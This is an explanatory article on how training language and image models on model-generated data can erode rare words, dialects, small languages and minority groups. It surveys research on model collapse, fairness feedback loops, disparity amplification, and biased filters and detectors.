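# How training on model-generated data affects low-resource languages, dialects and minority groups

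## What is model-induced distribution shift, and which groups are in the tail?

Language models learn from very large collections of text, mostly from the web, and earlier language models wrote some of that text. This may not matter much in a language with millions of web pages, but in a language with a few thousand, one person with a translation tool can produce a large share of the available text.

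Greenlandic shows how this can start. Roughly 60,000 people speak it, and it had its own edition of Wikipedia. Over two decades, only one or two Greenlandic users contributed. Machine translators, at first experimental ones and later tools such as Google Translate, supplied article text that was often nonsense. The committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions cited this text as one reason for accepting the proposal to close the edition (*Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*).

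Developers commonly include Wikipedia in their training text. If a program that gathers web pages copies such an article and files it as Greenlandic, the next model learns from it as if a Greenlander had written it. That model then writes Greenlandic with the inherited mistakes and perhaps some new ones, and somebody posts that too. The committee's decision documents only the first part of this process, the writing and posting of machine text. It doesn't show whether any later model became worse at Greenlandic as a result, which is much harder to establish.

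### The kinds of shift

A distribution here is how often each kind of item, such as a word, a language or a type of face, appears in the data. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, introduced the term model-induced distribution shift (MIDS) for changes that earlier models caused in the available data through their outputs or decisions. The damage lasts because the changed data become the "ground truth" for the next model, the answers it learns to treat as correct. The paper groups three known phenomena under the term and then tests them on image data.

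In a fairness feedback loop, a model's biased predictions become the labels or outcomes that later models learn from. If a filter for abusive posts flags harmless posts in a dialect, and the company trains its next filter on those flags, the new filter learns to associate the dialect with abuse. Wyllie and colleagues give an example that predates machine learning, the "redlining" maps of the 1930s, which marked Black and Jewish neighbourhoods in American cities as bad risks. Banks and government agencies probably used the maps to decide who got loans, and the refusals helped keep those neighbourhoods poor.

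Model collapse occurs in generative models, which produce text or images. When each model is trained on the previous model's output, as in the Greenlandic chain, quality and diversity decline over several rounds, starting with rare material.

Disparity amplification needs no generated text at all. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described a speech recognizer that makes more errors on a minority accent. People with that accent give up on it and stop supplying recordings, so the retrained recognizer is worse for those who remain. In their model of the process, the expected number of users from group *k* in the next round is

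λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average error, ν the fraction of users who stay at that level of error, and bₖ the number of newcomers. The group does not have to be small at the start. In one simulation two groups began with 1,000 members each and similar, high accuracy. Chance fluctuations gave one of them slightly fewer samples, the classifier shifted to suit the other, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the first. This depends on the assumption that people leave in proportion to the errors they meet, which is a poor fit for a service they cannot avoid. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, which restated the model a year later, adds an awkward detail: overall accuracy can improve (2019) while this happens, since the shrinking group counts for less and less in the total.

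The three can occur together. For example, a classifier may label images that a generator produced, which combines a fairness feedback loop with model collapse. If the resulting system then serves some people so badly that they leave, disparity amplification follows. Wyllie and colleagues call steps such as automatic labelling and sampling "enablers", which carry a model's errors into the data but are not themselves shifts.

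### Generations and the early loss of tails

A generation is one round of training in such a chain. Generation 0 trains on the original data, generation 1 trains at least partly on the output of generation 0, and so on. A generation is not the same as a product release. Companies usually change a commercial model's size, training method and choice of data between releases, so comparing two products reveals little about the effect of generated text alone.

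How far the distribution shifts depends largely on what happens to the older data. Under replacement, the developer discards it and trains each generation of the model only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, the developer keeps everything and adds each new batch. All the original data then remain in the training set, but if every batch is the same size as the original, their share falls to half at generation 1 and a tenth at generation 9. In mixed schemes, each generation sees a fixed portion of the original data.

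The best-known study of such chains, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024, *Nature*), distinguishes early from late model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the distribution (its rare cases). In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original distribution and has often lost most of its variety.

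In their simplest argument for the early loss, each generation draws a finite number of samples, *M*, and the next model copies the frequencies in that set. An item with a probability below 1/*M* will appear less than once per set on average. If a set misses it, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and when each generation's data replaces the previous data, the item can never return. If the process continues indefinitely, only one item remains, and each item's chance of being that item equals its share of the original data. Sampling alone causes this, even if no model is biased or badly built.

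Real language models do not copy frequencies exactly, so Shumailov and colleagues also ran an experiment and measured the result by perplexity, the usual metric in this literature. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 34 equally likely ones.

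The experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the fine-tuned model then generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size to train the next generation. When the researchers kept none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, it rose only slightly. Later generations produced more and more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that the original model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

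Shumailov and colleagues say that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalized groups. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it, since they did not score any language, dialect or group separately. They also generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so part of the narrowing may come from that method rather than from repeated training. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so common material affects it most. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which studied models repeatedly trained on synthetic text from a dataset of biographies, found that demographic disparities grew even when perplexity improved.

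"Model collapse" has meanwhile become a loose term. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions in use:

1. a catastrophic rise in the model's average error on real data;
2. any rise at all in that error;
3. a rise that continues without limit over the generations;
4. variance that shrinks towards zero, so that outputs become nearly identical;
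5. a change in the scaling law, so that extra data help less than they used to;
6. the disappearance or blurring together of whole clusters ("modes") of the real data;
7. the disappearance of the tail;
8. the appearance of invented material that the real data would not support.

*Context Collapse* (2026) repeats the count, so the field has not settled on one definition since. The differences matter because the same result can be collapse under one definition and not under another. Schaeffer and colleagues, who think the most dramatic forms of collapse are avoidable in practice, noted that perplexity in an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment rose, fell back and then levelled off. They concluded that the experiment showed the eighth kind of collapse but not the seventh. This seems slightly too strict, because a drift towards text the original model found most probable is what one would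 expect if the tail were thinning. Still, nobody in that experiment tracked particular rare items to see whether they vanished, and the case for early tail loss rests more on the sampling argument than on the language results.

The seventh definition is the one that matters for small languages and minority groups, and "model collapse" has that sense from here on. Schaeffer and colleagues also treat the loss of the tail as a serious concern, and mention that it could disproportionately affect marginalized or historically disadvantaged communities.

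### What counts as the tail

"Tail" can refer to three things. It can mean a whole language or group that is rare in the data, such as Greenlandic. It can also mean a rare form within a language, even one that is common in the data, such as the French feminine plural *présidentes*. People also sometimes say a group is in the tail because models are inaccurate for it, whatever its share of the data.

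Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, distinguishes the loss of diversity across languages from the loss within them, and argues that researchers have neglected the second. Repeated training on model output could strip English of its less common words without affecting any small language. Dialects can fall under either kind of loss, because a dialect of English can be counted as a rare language or as a set of rare forms within English, measured against the prestige variety that schools and official writing favour.

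Models are also not always less accurate in rarer languages. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) put 100 statistical questions to eight models in English and four languages of Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, the fewest of the five. Yet on questions about Nigeria, the models lost less than 3 points when asked in Pidgin instead of English, compared with 9 points for Yoruba. Afolabi and colleagues' explanation is that Pidgin derives from English, so a model can read much of it through English.

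Models can also do poorly in languages with plenty of digital text, such as Japanese. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested reading comprehension in 12 languages on three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models scored between 51% and 59% in Japanese, where native speakers scored 98%. GPT-4o did better in Catalan (92%) than in English (82%), which has much more digital text.

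The number of speakers is an equally poor guide to which groups are in the tail. Vanmassenhove points out that Bengali is the seventh most spoken language in the world but falls outside the top 50 for localization, the adaptation of software and websites to a language. A group can also be in the tail without having a language of its own. When Afolabi and colleagues asked questions in English, the best-supported language, the models correctly answered roughly 50% of those about Britain and the United States but 20% of those about Nigeria.

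*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) also counts a community as low-resource if it lacks the money or computing power to collect data and train models. It adds that a community can dominate one dataset and be marginal in another. This definition is a sensible description of who is vulnerable, but it is too broad for measurement. Researchers have to specify which tail they are studying, and a result for one is weak evidence for the others. The *Nature* experiment, for instance, concerned probable and improbable sequences within English.

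### A gap that exists and a gap that widens

Models already perform worse in some languages than in others. On the British and American questions in *NaijaFacts*, average accuracy across the eight models fell from about 50% in English to about 27% in Yoruba. The gap varies widely by model and task. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results on Global-MMLU, a broad knowledge test available in 42 languages, where Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's is 87.0%.

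A model trained entirely on human writing could show the same gap, because people have put far less Yoruba than English online, so these tests are not evidence about the effects of generated text. They were also run at a single point in time, while the claim is that Yoruba loses more than English over generations of training on model output. Testing that claim requires scoring each language separately in at least two generations of the same chain of models.

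Even then, the comparison depends on whether losses are measured in points or relative to each group's starting score. In an invented example, the score for English falls from 50% to 45% over a few generations and the score for Yoruba from 27% to 22%. Both lose 5 points, so the gap stays at 23 points, but English has lost a tenth of its starting score and Yoruba nearly a fifth.

A low starting score can also make a loss look small. In *NaijaFacts*, switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on questions about Britain and the United States, but by only 9 on questions about Nigeria. The drop was smaller for Nigeria because the models answered so few of these questions correctly in English that their scores had little room to fall, not because they were better at Yoruba on that subject.

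## Why would a small group lose more than a large one?

Size is only one reason a group can lose more than others when models train on other models' output. Chance matters more when there are few examples, and the same amount of generated text makes up a larger share of a small collection. Other mechanisms can harm a group of almost any size. Users leave services that work badly for them, and filters remove text that doesn't resemble what their designers had in mind. Some of these mechanisms are supported by proofs about very simple models and some by measurements of real data, while others are still plausible guesses.

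### Sampling

Suppose an item has a share *p* of the text that a model generates, and the next training set contains *n* independent samples of that text. The probability that the item is missing altogether is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For an item with a share of 0.1%, this is 37% at *n* = 1,000 and less than 0.01% at *n* = 10,000. Even if the item does appear, its share in the sample will differ somewhat from its true share. The typical error, relative to the true share, is

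√((1 − p) / (np))

At *n* = 10,000 this comes to 32% for the 0.1% item and 1% for an item that makes up half of the text. One unlucky sample can easily reduce the rare item's share by a third.

Sampling alone leaves a rare word's share of the text unchanged on average. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved this for a simple model of public text. The model has a fixed number of words, and each generation replaces some fraction of them with words drawn in proportion to how often they currently occur. The expected share of any set of words, such as a single rare word or what Riis calls a "dialect cluster", stays the same from one generation to the next. The harm comes when a word disappears by chance, because it can't be drawn again, whereas later draws can reverse any smaller loss.

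As in the argument by Shumailov and colleagues, a dialect's chance of eventually taking over the whole text equals its starting share, so a dialect with a tenth of the words would die out nine times in ten. Riis also shows that the fraction of text replaced per generation affects only how long this takes. Replacing a quarter of the text at a time produces 44% as much random variation per generation as replacing all of it. The same mathematics describes a gene variant that has no effect on survival. Riis's analysis assumes that new text gradually replaces the original, so it does not cover cases where new text is added and the original is kept.

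Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original text. By their formula, if each model trains only on the previous model's output, a word that occurs once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. A word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance, and one that occurs a hundred times is almost certain to survive.

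Sampling therefore doesn't endanger a whole language with a million words in a corpus, but it does endanger that language's rare words. A word that speakers use about once in every million words would appear around 1,000 times in a billion-word English collection, but only about once in a million-word collection in a small language. If models regenerate both collections ten times at their original sizes, the English word will almost certainly survive and the other probably won't.

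Riis also measured this kind of loss, using trigram models trained on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. These models predict each word from the two before it. After 12 generations of full replacement, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary was left, but only 17% to 21% of the three-word sequences. A sequence is more easily lost because all three words have to survive and appear again in the same order. Modern language models give some probability even to phrases they have never seen, so a loss need not be permanent in the same way.

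In another test, Riis inserted variant spellings into Austen's text, and repeated sampling made them rarer relative to the usual ones. Riis presents this as a possible benefit, but it would be a loss for a dialect whose writers use their own spellings to show how they speak.

### Sharpening

Models often generate text with different probabilities from the ones they learned. Users and developers tend to choose settings that favour likely continuations, because the output is usually more coherent. The best-known setting is temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 0.8, the power is 1.25.

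As a stylised example, suppose this happened directly to the shares of two groups. A minority with share *p* would have a share in the next generation of

p′ = p^1.25 / (p^1.25 + (1 − p)^1.25)

A group that starts at a 10% share falls to 6.0%, 3.1% and then 1.4% over three generations. A group that starts at 40% falls to 31% in the same time, keeping more than three quarters of its share, while the smaller group keeps less than a seventh. Unlike sampling error, this effect always reduces the minority's share, and a larger corpus does not prevent it.

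The calculation is a poor forecast for languages because real decoding (the step that turns a model's probabilities into text) chooses one token at a time, given the text so far, rather than choosing between groups. Someone who asks for Swahili will normally get Swahili, however small its share of the training data. Jarvis and colleagues accept that a multilingual model is unlikely to collapse in this way if users tell it which language to write, but add that steering a model by its prompt can introduce its own biases.

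This explanation may fit dialects better. Riis analysed a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most probable continuation. Two kinds of text can then coexist in any proportion if they never share a context, meaning the few preceding words from which the model predicts the next. If they share a context and continue it differently, the less common continuation disappears at once.

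Unrelated languages share few contexts, but a dialect shares many with the standard form of its language. Speakers of African American Language can say "he at home" where mainstream English has "he is at home". If "is" is the most common next word, a model that always picks the most likely word will write "is" every time. Naming the dialect in the prompt may prevent this, but just asking for English will not. Riis's proof covers only simple models with short contexts, and extending it to dialects in large language models is speculative.

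### Dilution

Ten million generated words make up about 1% of a collection that also contains a billion human words, but 50% of one that contains ten million human words. This arithmetic holds however models behave, but it doesn't show how much generated text each language will receive.

Jarvis and colleagues expect synthetic text to make up a larger share of the text in a poor community's language than in a rich one's, even though the poor community generates less of it in total. Generating text is much cheaper than writing and publishing it, so they expect the amount of synthetic text to depend on the number of speakers, while the amount of human text depends on a community's access to resources. If people instead generated text in the same proportions as they already write it, every language would end up with roughly the same percentage of synthetic text. High-resource languages might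 then even suffer more at first, because synthetic data can do more damage in large datasets.

This is a plausible conjecture. Speakers of a small language may have less access to models, or may avoid them because the models write their language badly. But the Greenlandic Wikipedia acquired machine-translated articles even though hardly any Greenlanders contributed, so a language can have this problem even if few of its speakers generate text with models.

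A community might also choose to generate text. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people even modest wages to produce the training data for a large language model would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training it. Few small communities can afford that, but generated text is a cheap way to keep their language visible in a shared dataset. They describe this as a race in which marginalized communities may have to "poison their data" to avoid sliding further into the tail.

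A higher share of synthetic data could also make the human text a community collects less useful. In a theoretical model by Jarvis and colleagues, cutting the error to a tenth requires going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 if all the data is clean, but to 100,000 if 10% of it is synthetic. The size of the increase depends on the assumed quality of the synthetic data, and the model does not deal specifically with small languages. But it suggests why dilution would matter more to a community that cannot collect another 90,000 examples.

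### Users who leave

In disparity amplification, the group that loses users also loses influence over the next model, because the developer minimises the average error over whoever is left. Two groups of equal size with equal error rates can stay that way indefinitely if nothing disturbs them. Hashimoto and colleagues asked whether the balance would survive a small disturbance. For a broad class of error measures, the balance is unstable if

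S · |ν′(R)| / K > 1 − ν(R)

Here ν(*R*) is the fraction of users who stay at an average error of *R*, |ν′(*R*)| is how steeply that fraction falls as errors rise, and *K* is the number of groups. *S* measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users affects the groups' errors. The right-hand side is the fraction of users who leave in each round. Newcomers replace them, so a steady supply of newcomers helps to restore the balance.

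In their worked example, every member of one group has the value −1 and every member of the other has the value 1. The model must use a single number for everyone, and a user's error is the squared distance from that number. Zero is fair, since it gives everyone an error of 1. If the fraction of users who stay is e^(−R), then *S* is 4 and the left-hand side (0.74) exceeds the right-hand side (0.63), so the balance is unstable. A small imbalance grows by about 10% per round, because the model's number shifts towards the larger group's value and members of the smaller group leave faster.

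The problem is worse if the error is measured as absolute distance. The best single number is then the larger group's value whenever one group is even slightly larger, and the balance is unstable whatever we assume about how readily people leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues also derived a condition under which a minority's share of users stays above a chosen minimum. Suppose a group makes up 15% of newcomers, and the service never keeps more than 90% of any group from one round to the next. If the group starts with more than 10% of all users, its share will stay above 10% as long as the service keeps at least 85% of the group's members each round. The condition is hard to check because a company rarely knows exactly how errors affect whether users leave, and it may not know who belongs to which group.

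Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization, does not require group labels. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the data as they are. The robust version minimises the average error under the worst possible reweighting of the data within a set limit. If the limit is wide enough for the smallest group that the developer wants to protect, this worst-case error is at least as high as that group's average error. Minimising it therefore limits the average error of every group of that size or larger. In practice, the training procedure ignores examples whose error is below a threshold and squares the amount by which the others exceed it.

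In the simulation where ordinary training gradually lost one of two equal groups, robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. When Hashimoto and colleagues made one group 1% of the data, the model's accuracy for that group was still 75%.

They also tried the method on autocomplete, training simple models on varying mixes of tweets in African American and Standard American English. They had 1,000 online workers copy tweets in one of the two dialects using the resulting keyboard, then rate it and say whether they would keep using it. Robust training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the fraction who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for Standard American English. These figures come from a long-run simulation based on the workers' answers, not from observing users of a real service, and the workers may have been copying a dialect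 that was not their own.

Robust training protects whichever examples have high errors, and these need not belong to a disadvantaged group. Wyllie and colleagues make this objection, and Hashimoto and colleagues themselves warn that outliers or malicious data can look just like a minority. Badly machine-translated text in a small language may well look like one too, and robust training would then give extra weight to the text that is damaging the language.

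### Filters and detectors

Developers throw away much of the text they collect from the web. *AboutMe* (2024) describes two common kinds of quality filter. One scores a page by its similarity to texts the developers consider good. The other applies rules about length, repetition, symbols and how often common English words appear. Either kind could unintentionally disadvantage a dialect.

Suppose a filter keeps 80% of majority texts and 60% of minority texts, and is applied to each generation's output before the next round of training. A minority that starts at 10% of the text falls to 4.5% in three generations. At the same rates, a group that starts at half of the text falls to 30%, so its larger size gives it little protection.

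Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 automatic filters on web pages that a classifier had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to the African American Language pages, which makes those pages more likely to be removed. African American Language pages made up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, a training collection with little filtering, but 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a model rates as educational.

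C4, a widely used collection of web pages, exists with and without a filter that removes pages containing words on a block list. The filter removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of those labelled as African American Language. Jarvis and colleagues point out that such a list also undoes marginalized groups' attempts to reclaim a slur, since it removes the word no matter who uses it.

The classifier's labels are unreliable, though. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check a sample from C4, and they found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages labelled with the lowest confidence but only 23% of those labelled with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rap artists' names. The native speakers also judged many of the genuine examples inappropriate for a model to imitate, so not every removal is a loss. However, the block list reduced all 17 grammatical features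 that a separate tool can detect. The omission of "is", the most common of them before filtering, became much rarer.

A filter's effect depends on what kind of text it favours. Riis compared two rules for publishing generated text in an artificial language with five symbols. When models republished whatever they generated, patterns too long for the basic model's context disappeared almost completely within 40 generations. When the rule favoured text with such patterns, the process settled into a state that preserved many of them. A filter that favoured good dialect writing might help a dialect survive. Filters modelled on encyclopedia articles do not necessarily have the opposite effect, since two of the three exceptions in the study by Deas and colleagues used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

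A more recent concern is the detectors that developers may use to keep generated text out of their training data. Jarvis and colleagues fear that these will reject authentic but uncommon language. In the best-known evidence of bias, however, the detectors were probably penalising plain language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven got wrong had unusually low perplexity, probably because the writers used common words in predictable ways.

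The pattern doesn't hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that non-native speakers of Czech write less predictably than native speakers, on average, and Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, cites the study as finding no systematic bias. For English, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison of 16 systems in which learners' essays were still labeled machine-written more often.

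Dialects have had less attention. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors on human writing and reported lower recall for African American English than for Standard American English in all four, by 1 to 26 points. Recall here seems to mean the share of human texts correctly recognised as human, though the paper is not clear about this, and the texts came from different sources. School essays by African American students scored slightly higher than essays by white students on all four detectors. So the dialect gap, if it is real, seems to depend more on how a text is written than on who wrote it.

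Small languages have a more basic problem: most detectors were built for English. Ozaman tested five public English-trained detectors on Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT's release. One flagged 81% of them as machine-written. Another flagged none, but it also failed to flag any machine text. When Ozaman adjusted the detectors' thresholds to flag about 1% of human Kazakh text, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

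Ozaman was concerned about false accusations against students, but the same errors could also skew a corpus if a developer used such a tool to clean it. The detector that flagged 81% of human passages flagged only 52% of machine passages from the four main generators tested. In a collection that was half human and half machine, removing everything it flagged would raise the machine share to 72%.

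A detector built for a low-resource language can catch most machine text. Ozaman's detector for Kazakh wrongly flagged only 0.9% of human passages and caught 85% of machine text from generators it was trained on, although Ozaman chose the final settings after seeing the test results. It caught only 61% of text from two models made specifically for Kazakh, so even a purpose-built detector may miss text from the models a community is most likely to use.

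### What is proved, measured and conjectured

Jarvis and colleagues list eight mechanisms in a table, with the expected effect of each on low-resource communities. Five of them are dilution, the loss of tails, poorer returns from extra data, the cost of human data and biased curation. The other three concern how models represent language and are more speculative. The table doesn't include disparity amplification, perhaps because it doesn't require generated text.

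In "value-lock", models keep reproducing older and more frequent meanings of words after a community has changed how it uses them. Repeated training on model output would presumably strengthen this. Jarvis and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-2, an early language model, drifted towards right-leaning text after repeated training on its own output, even though the original news articles were politically balanced. Such training can therefore create a slant even when neither side starts with less data, but the experiment didn't test minority viewpoints specifically.

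Another reason is language drift. Models often handle a small language by relying on what they learned from larger ones, and further training on a narrow task can weaken that shared knowledge. Jarvis and colleagues expect repeated training to weaken it faster in small languages, and offer a preliminary perplexity experiment as evidence.

The last possible reason is word structure. Turkish and Swahili build long words out of many parts, so they have more distinct word forms than English, and each form is rarer on average. These forms should therefore be easier to lose, according to the sampling argument. But models process pieces of words, and a model that has kept the pieces can rebuild a form. Jarvis and colleagues treat the outcome as an open question.

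| Mechanism | Proved in a simplified model | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Rare items can vanish permanently, with no average change in share | Loss of words and phrases in trigram models | Greater loss of rare words in small languages |
| Sharpening | Less common continuations disappear at temperature zero | – | Faster loss of dialect forms than of whole languages |
| Dilution | The arithmetic of shares | – | Generated text follows population while human text follows resources |
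| Poorer returns from data | More data needed for the same improvement | – | A heavier burden on small communities |
| Disparity amplification | Conditions for an unstable balance | Stated willingness to keep using autocomplete | The same loop in deployed language models |
| Filters and detectors | Effect depends on what a rule rewards | Lower filter scores for dialect pages; many false alarms in Kazakh | Losses that compound over generations |
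| Value-lock | – | Political drift in GPT-2 | Loss of newer or reclaimed meanings |
| Language drift | – | A preliminary perplexity test | Faster erosion of small languages |
| Word structure | – | – | Different patterns of loss in languages with many word forms |

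## What happened to minority groups when models were retrained on their own output?

Several research teams have retrained small models on their own output and measured the results for each group separately. The gaps between groups often grew, but in some runs they stayed the same or shrank, and the smaller group was not consistently the one that did worse.

### Labels that drift

Wyllie and colleagues used four image datasets. Two contain digits, which are handwritten in ColoredMNIST and photographed on house fronts in ColoredSVHN. The researchers coloured each digit red or green to represent membership of a group, and trained classifiers to tell digits below five from the rest. They treated one of these two classes as the beneficial outcome, like approval for a loan, and assigned the colours so that a larger share of green digits than red ones belonged to it. In ColoredMNIST, half of the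 digits are green and half are red, but the beneficial class contains 70% of the green digits and 30% of the red ones.

The other two collections contain faces. In CelebA, the classifier predicts whether a celebrity's photograph carries the label "attractive", and the groups are men and women. In FairFace, it predicts gender, and the groups are seven races and two age bands.

A long chain of models needs a steady supply of new images and labels, so the team first trained several "oracle" models on the original data and treated their outputs as the truth. One oracle generates images, and the others label the class and the group. In the first experiment, the generation 0 classifier learned from generated images with oracle labels. Each later classifier learned from new images by the same generator, but with labels from the previous classifier. Because the generator stayed the same, only the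 labels drifted, so this is a fairness feedback loop without model collapse.

The team then tested each classifier on real images that it had not seen, using two measures of fairness. Demographic parity difference compares how often each group receives the beneficial prediction (ŷ = 1), whether or not it is correct:

|P(ŷ = 1 | red) − P(ŷ = 1 | green)|

Equalised odds difference also depends on the correct answers. It uses the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of deserving cases that get the beneficial prediction, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of undeserving cases that get it. The measure is the larger of the two gaps:

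max(|TPR_red − TPR_green|, |FPR_red − FPR_green|)

Equalised odds difference and demographic parity difference both run from 0 to 1, where 0 is the fairest score, but a classifier can score differently on each. A classifier that made no mistakes on ColoredMNIST would have an equalised odds difference of 0 but a demographic parity difference of 0.4, because the beneficial prediction is correct for 70% of green digits and only 30% of red ones. A classifier that gave every digit the beneficial prediction would score 0 on both.

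Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15%. On ColoredSVHN, both fairness measures worsened by roughly 0.2. On ColoredMNIST, the equalised odds difference rose from near zero to over 0.2, even though accuracy for red and green digits stayed within about 3 points of each other. This is possible if the classifier more and more often denies the beneficial label to red digits that should get it and gives it to green digits that shouldn't. Both colours then have a similar number of errors, so accuracy by group would not show most of the disparity.

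The face experiments are weaker evidence. On CelebA the classifiers performed close to chance from the start because the oracle generator produced far too many faces of the "unattractive" class, so retraining could do little further damage. The FairFace classifiers began at 57% accuracy on a two-class task and fell to chance within 10 generations. The accuracy gap between groups grew by 0.1 and the equalised odds difference by 0.2. Wyllie and colleagues stopped the face experiments after 5 to 10 generations, once the shift was visible, to save money and reduce carbon emissions. The results therefore don't show whether these gaps would have kept growing or levelled off.

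### A perfect score against the previous generation

A company that trains a classifier on labels produced by the previous one may well test it on such labels too. Wyllie and colleagues found that, in this kind of test, each classifier in the chain was nearly 100% accurate and had an equalised odds difference close to 0, even though the classifiers were getting steadily worse when measured against the original labels.

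One reason is that small errors add up. Suppose each classifier disagrees with the one before it on a different 0.4% of the images. Every test shows 99.6% accuracy, but after 40 generations 16% of the labels are wrong.

The other reason is that a copied bias doesn't count as an error when a model is tested against its predecessor's labels. Imagine a classifier that refuses the beneficial label to a fifth of the red digits that deserve it and to none of the green ones. If its successor copies it exactly, the gap in true positive rates is 0.2 by the original labels but 0 by the predecessor's, which mark the refused digits as undeserving. In the ColoredMNIST chain, the equalised odds difference measured against the previous generation's labels stayed below 0.06 on average, which many developers would probably accept, while the difference by the original labels grew to more than three times that.

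Demographic parity difference doesn't use correct answers, so its value on the same test images doesn't depend on which labels the company trusts. It would have shown the drift on ColoredSVHN. But it can't distinguish a bias the loop created from a difference already in the data, unless somebody kept the figure for generation 0.

### Images that drift

In the second experiment the images changed as well, because each generator was trained only on images from the one before it. A chain of classifiers was then trained on the generated images. The generators were variational autoencoders, a small and now dated kind of image model. To track the groups, the team generated 1,000 images with each generator and used the oracles to label them.

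The most dramatic result came from CelebA, where men made up 42% of the original photographs and eventually 0% of the generated ones. Wyllie and colleagues call this the complete erasure of the "minoritized" group, their term for a group that a system disadvantages. They applied the term to men after seeing which way the images drifted, so it does not reflect any earlier disadvantage in the data. Men were also too common in the original photographs to count as part of the distribution's tail.

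The final images were mostly of women whom the oracle called unattractive, a combination of gender and label that made up only 18% of the original data. The most common of the four combinations had been women labelled "attractive", at 40%. The oracles had learned from real photographs, and Wyllie and colleagues found in their work with digits that such a labeller becomes unreliable once the images no longer resemble the originals. Some of the shift in CelebA, perhaps including part of the disappearance of men, could therefore come from the oracles mislabelling badly blurred faces.

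No group disappeared in the ColoredMNIST or ColoredSVHN experiments. The ColoredMNIST generators eventually produced images resembling an 8, or all the digits on top of each other. Because 8 is in the beneficial class, that class came to dominate, but the colours stayed balanced. At generation 40, red and green digits of the beneficial class each made up around 40% of the images. The ColoredSVHN generators drifted towards a 3, and green digits of the beneficial class grew from 42% of the data to 60%, while the other combinations of colour and class made up less of it.

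The balance of gender, race and age in FairFace stayed roughly the same, even though the images deteriorated within a few generations. This result deserves as much weight as the one from CelebA, but it also depends on the oracles. The race oracle was right about 80% of the time on white faces and 45% on the rest. The team plotted only the most common race and age band in each generation, so a small group could have shrunk without the graph showing it. In explaining why their repair method failed on this dataset, they also mention that the generators produced too few non-white faces. This is hard to reconcile with a stable balance, and the experiment probably can't settle what happened to the smaller racial groups.

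| Dataset | Generation at which the images were no longer useful for training | What happened to the groups |
|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 15 | Red and green both survived in similar numbers |
| ColoredSVHN | 5 | Green digits of the beneficial class came to dominate |
| CelebA | 1 to 5 | Men fell from 42% to 0% |
| FairFace | 1 to 5 | Balance roughly kept, according to a weak labeller |

Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict which part of the data will come to dominate. Varying the sizes of the two colour groups in ColoredMNIST had little effect on the generated images or on the classifiers. This result fits poorly with the simple sampling argument, in which a group's share of the data determines its chance of survival. In these chains, the shape the generator drifted towards and the class or group that shape happened to resemble mattered more than group size.

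Colour may be unusually easy to preserve, though, because a red 7 and a green 7 have the same shape. A generator that has learned to draw one has mostly learned to draw the other.

A fairness score can be misleading when a system is failing. In one version of the digit experiments, every classifier learned from the oracle's labels instead of its predecessor's. These classifiers ended up 10 to 20 points less accurate than the chained ones, but had much better fairness scores, by as much as 0.6 on ColoredMNIST, because they eventually gave every image the beneficial prediction. The chained classifiers stayed more accurate because they had adapted to the changing images, but they eventually gave the beneficial prediction only to green digits.

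### Biographies from a small language model

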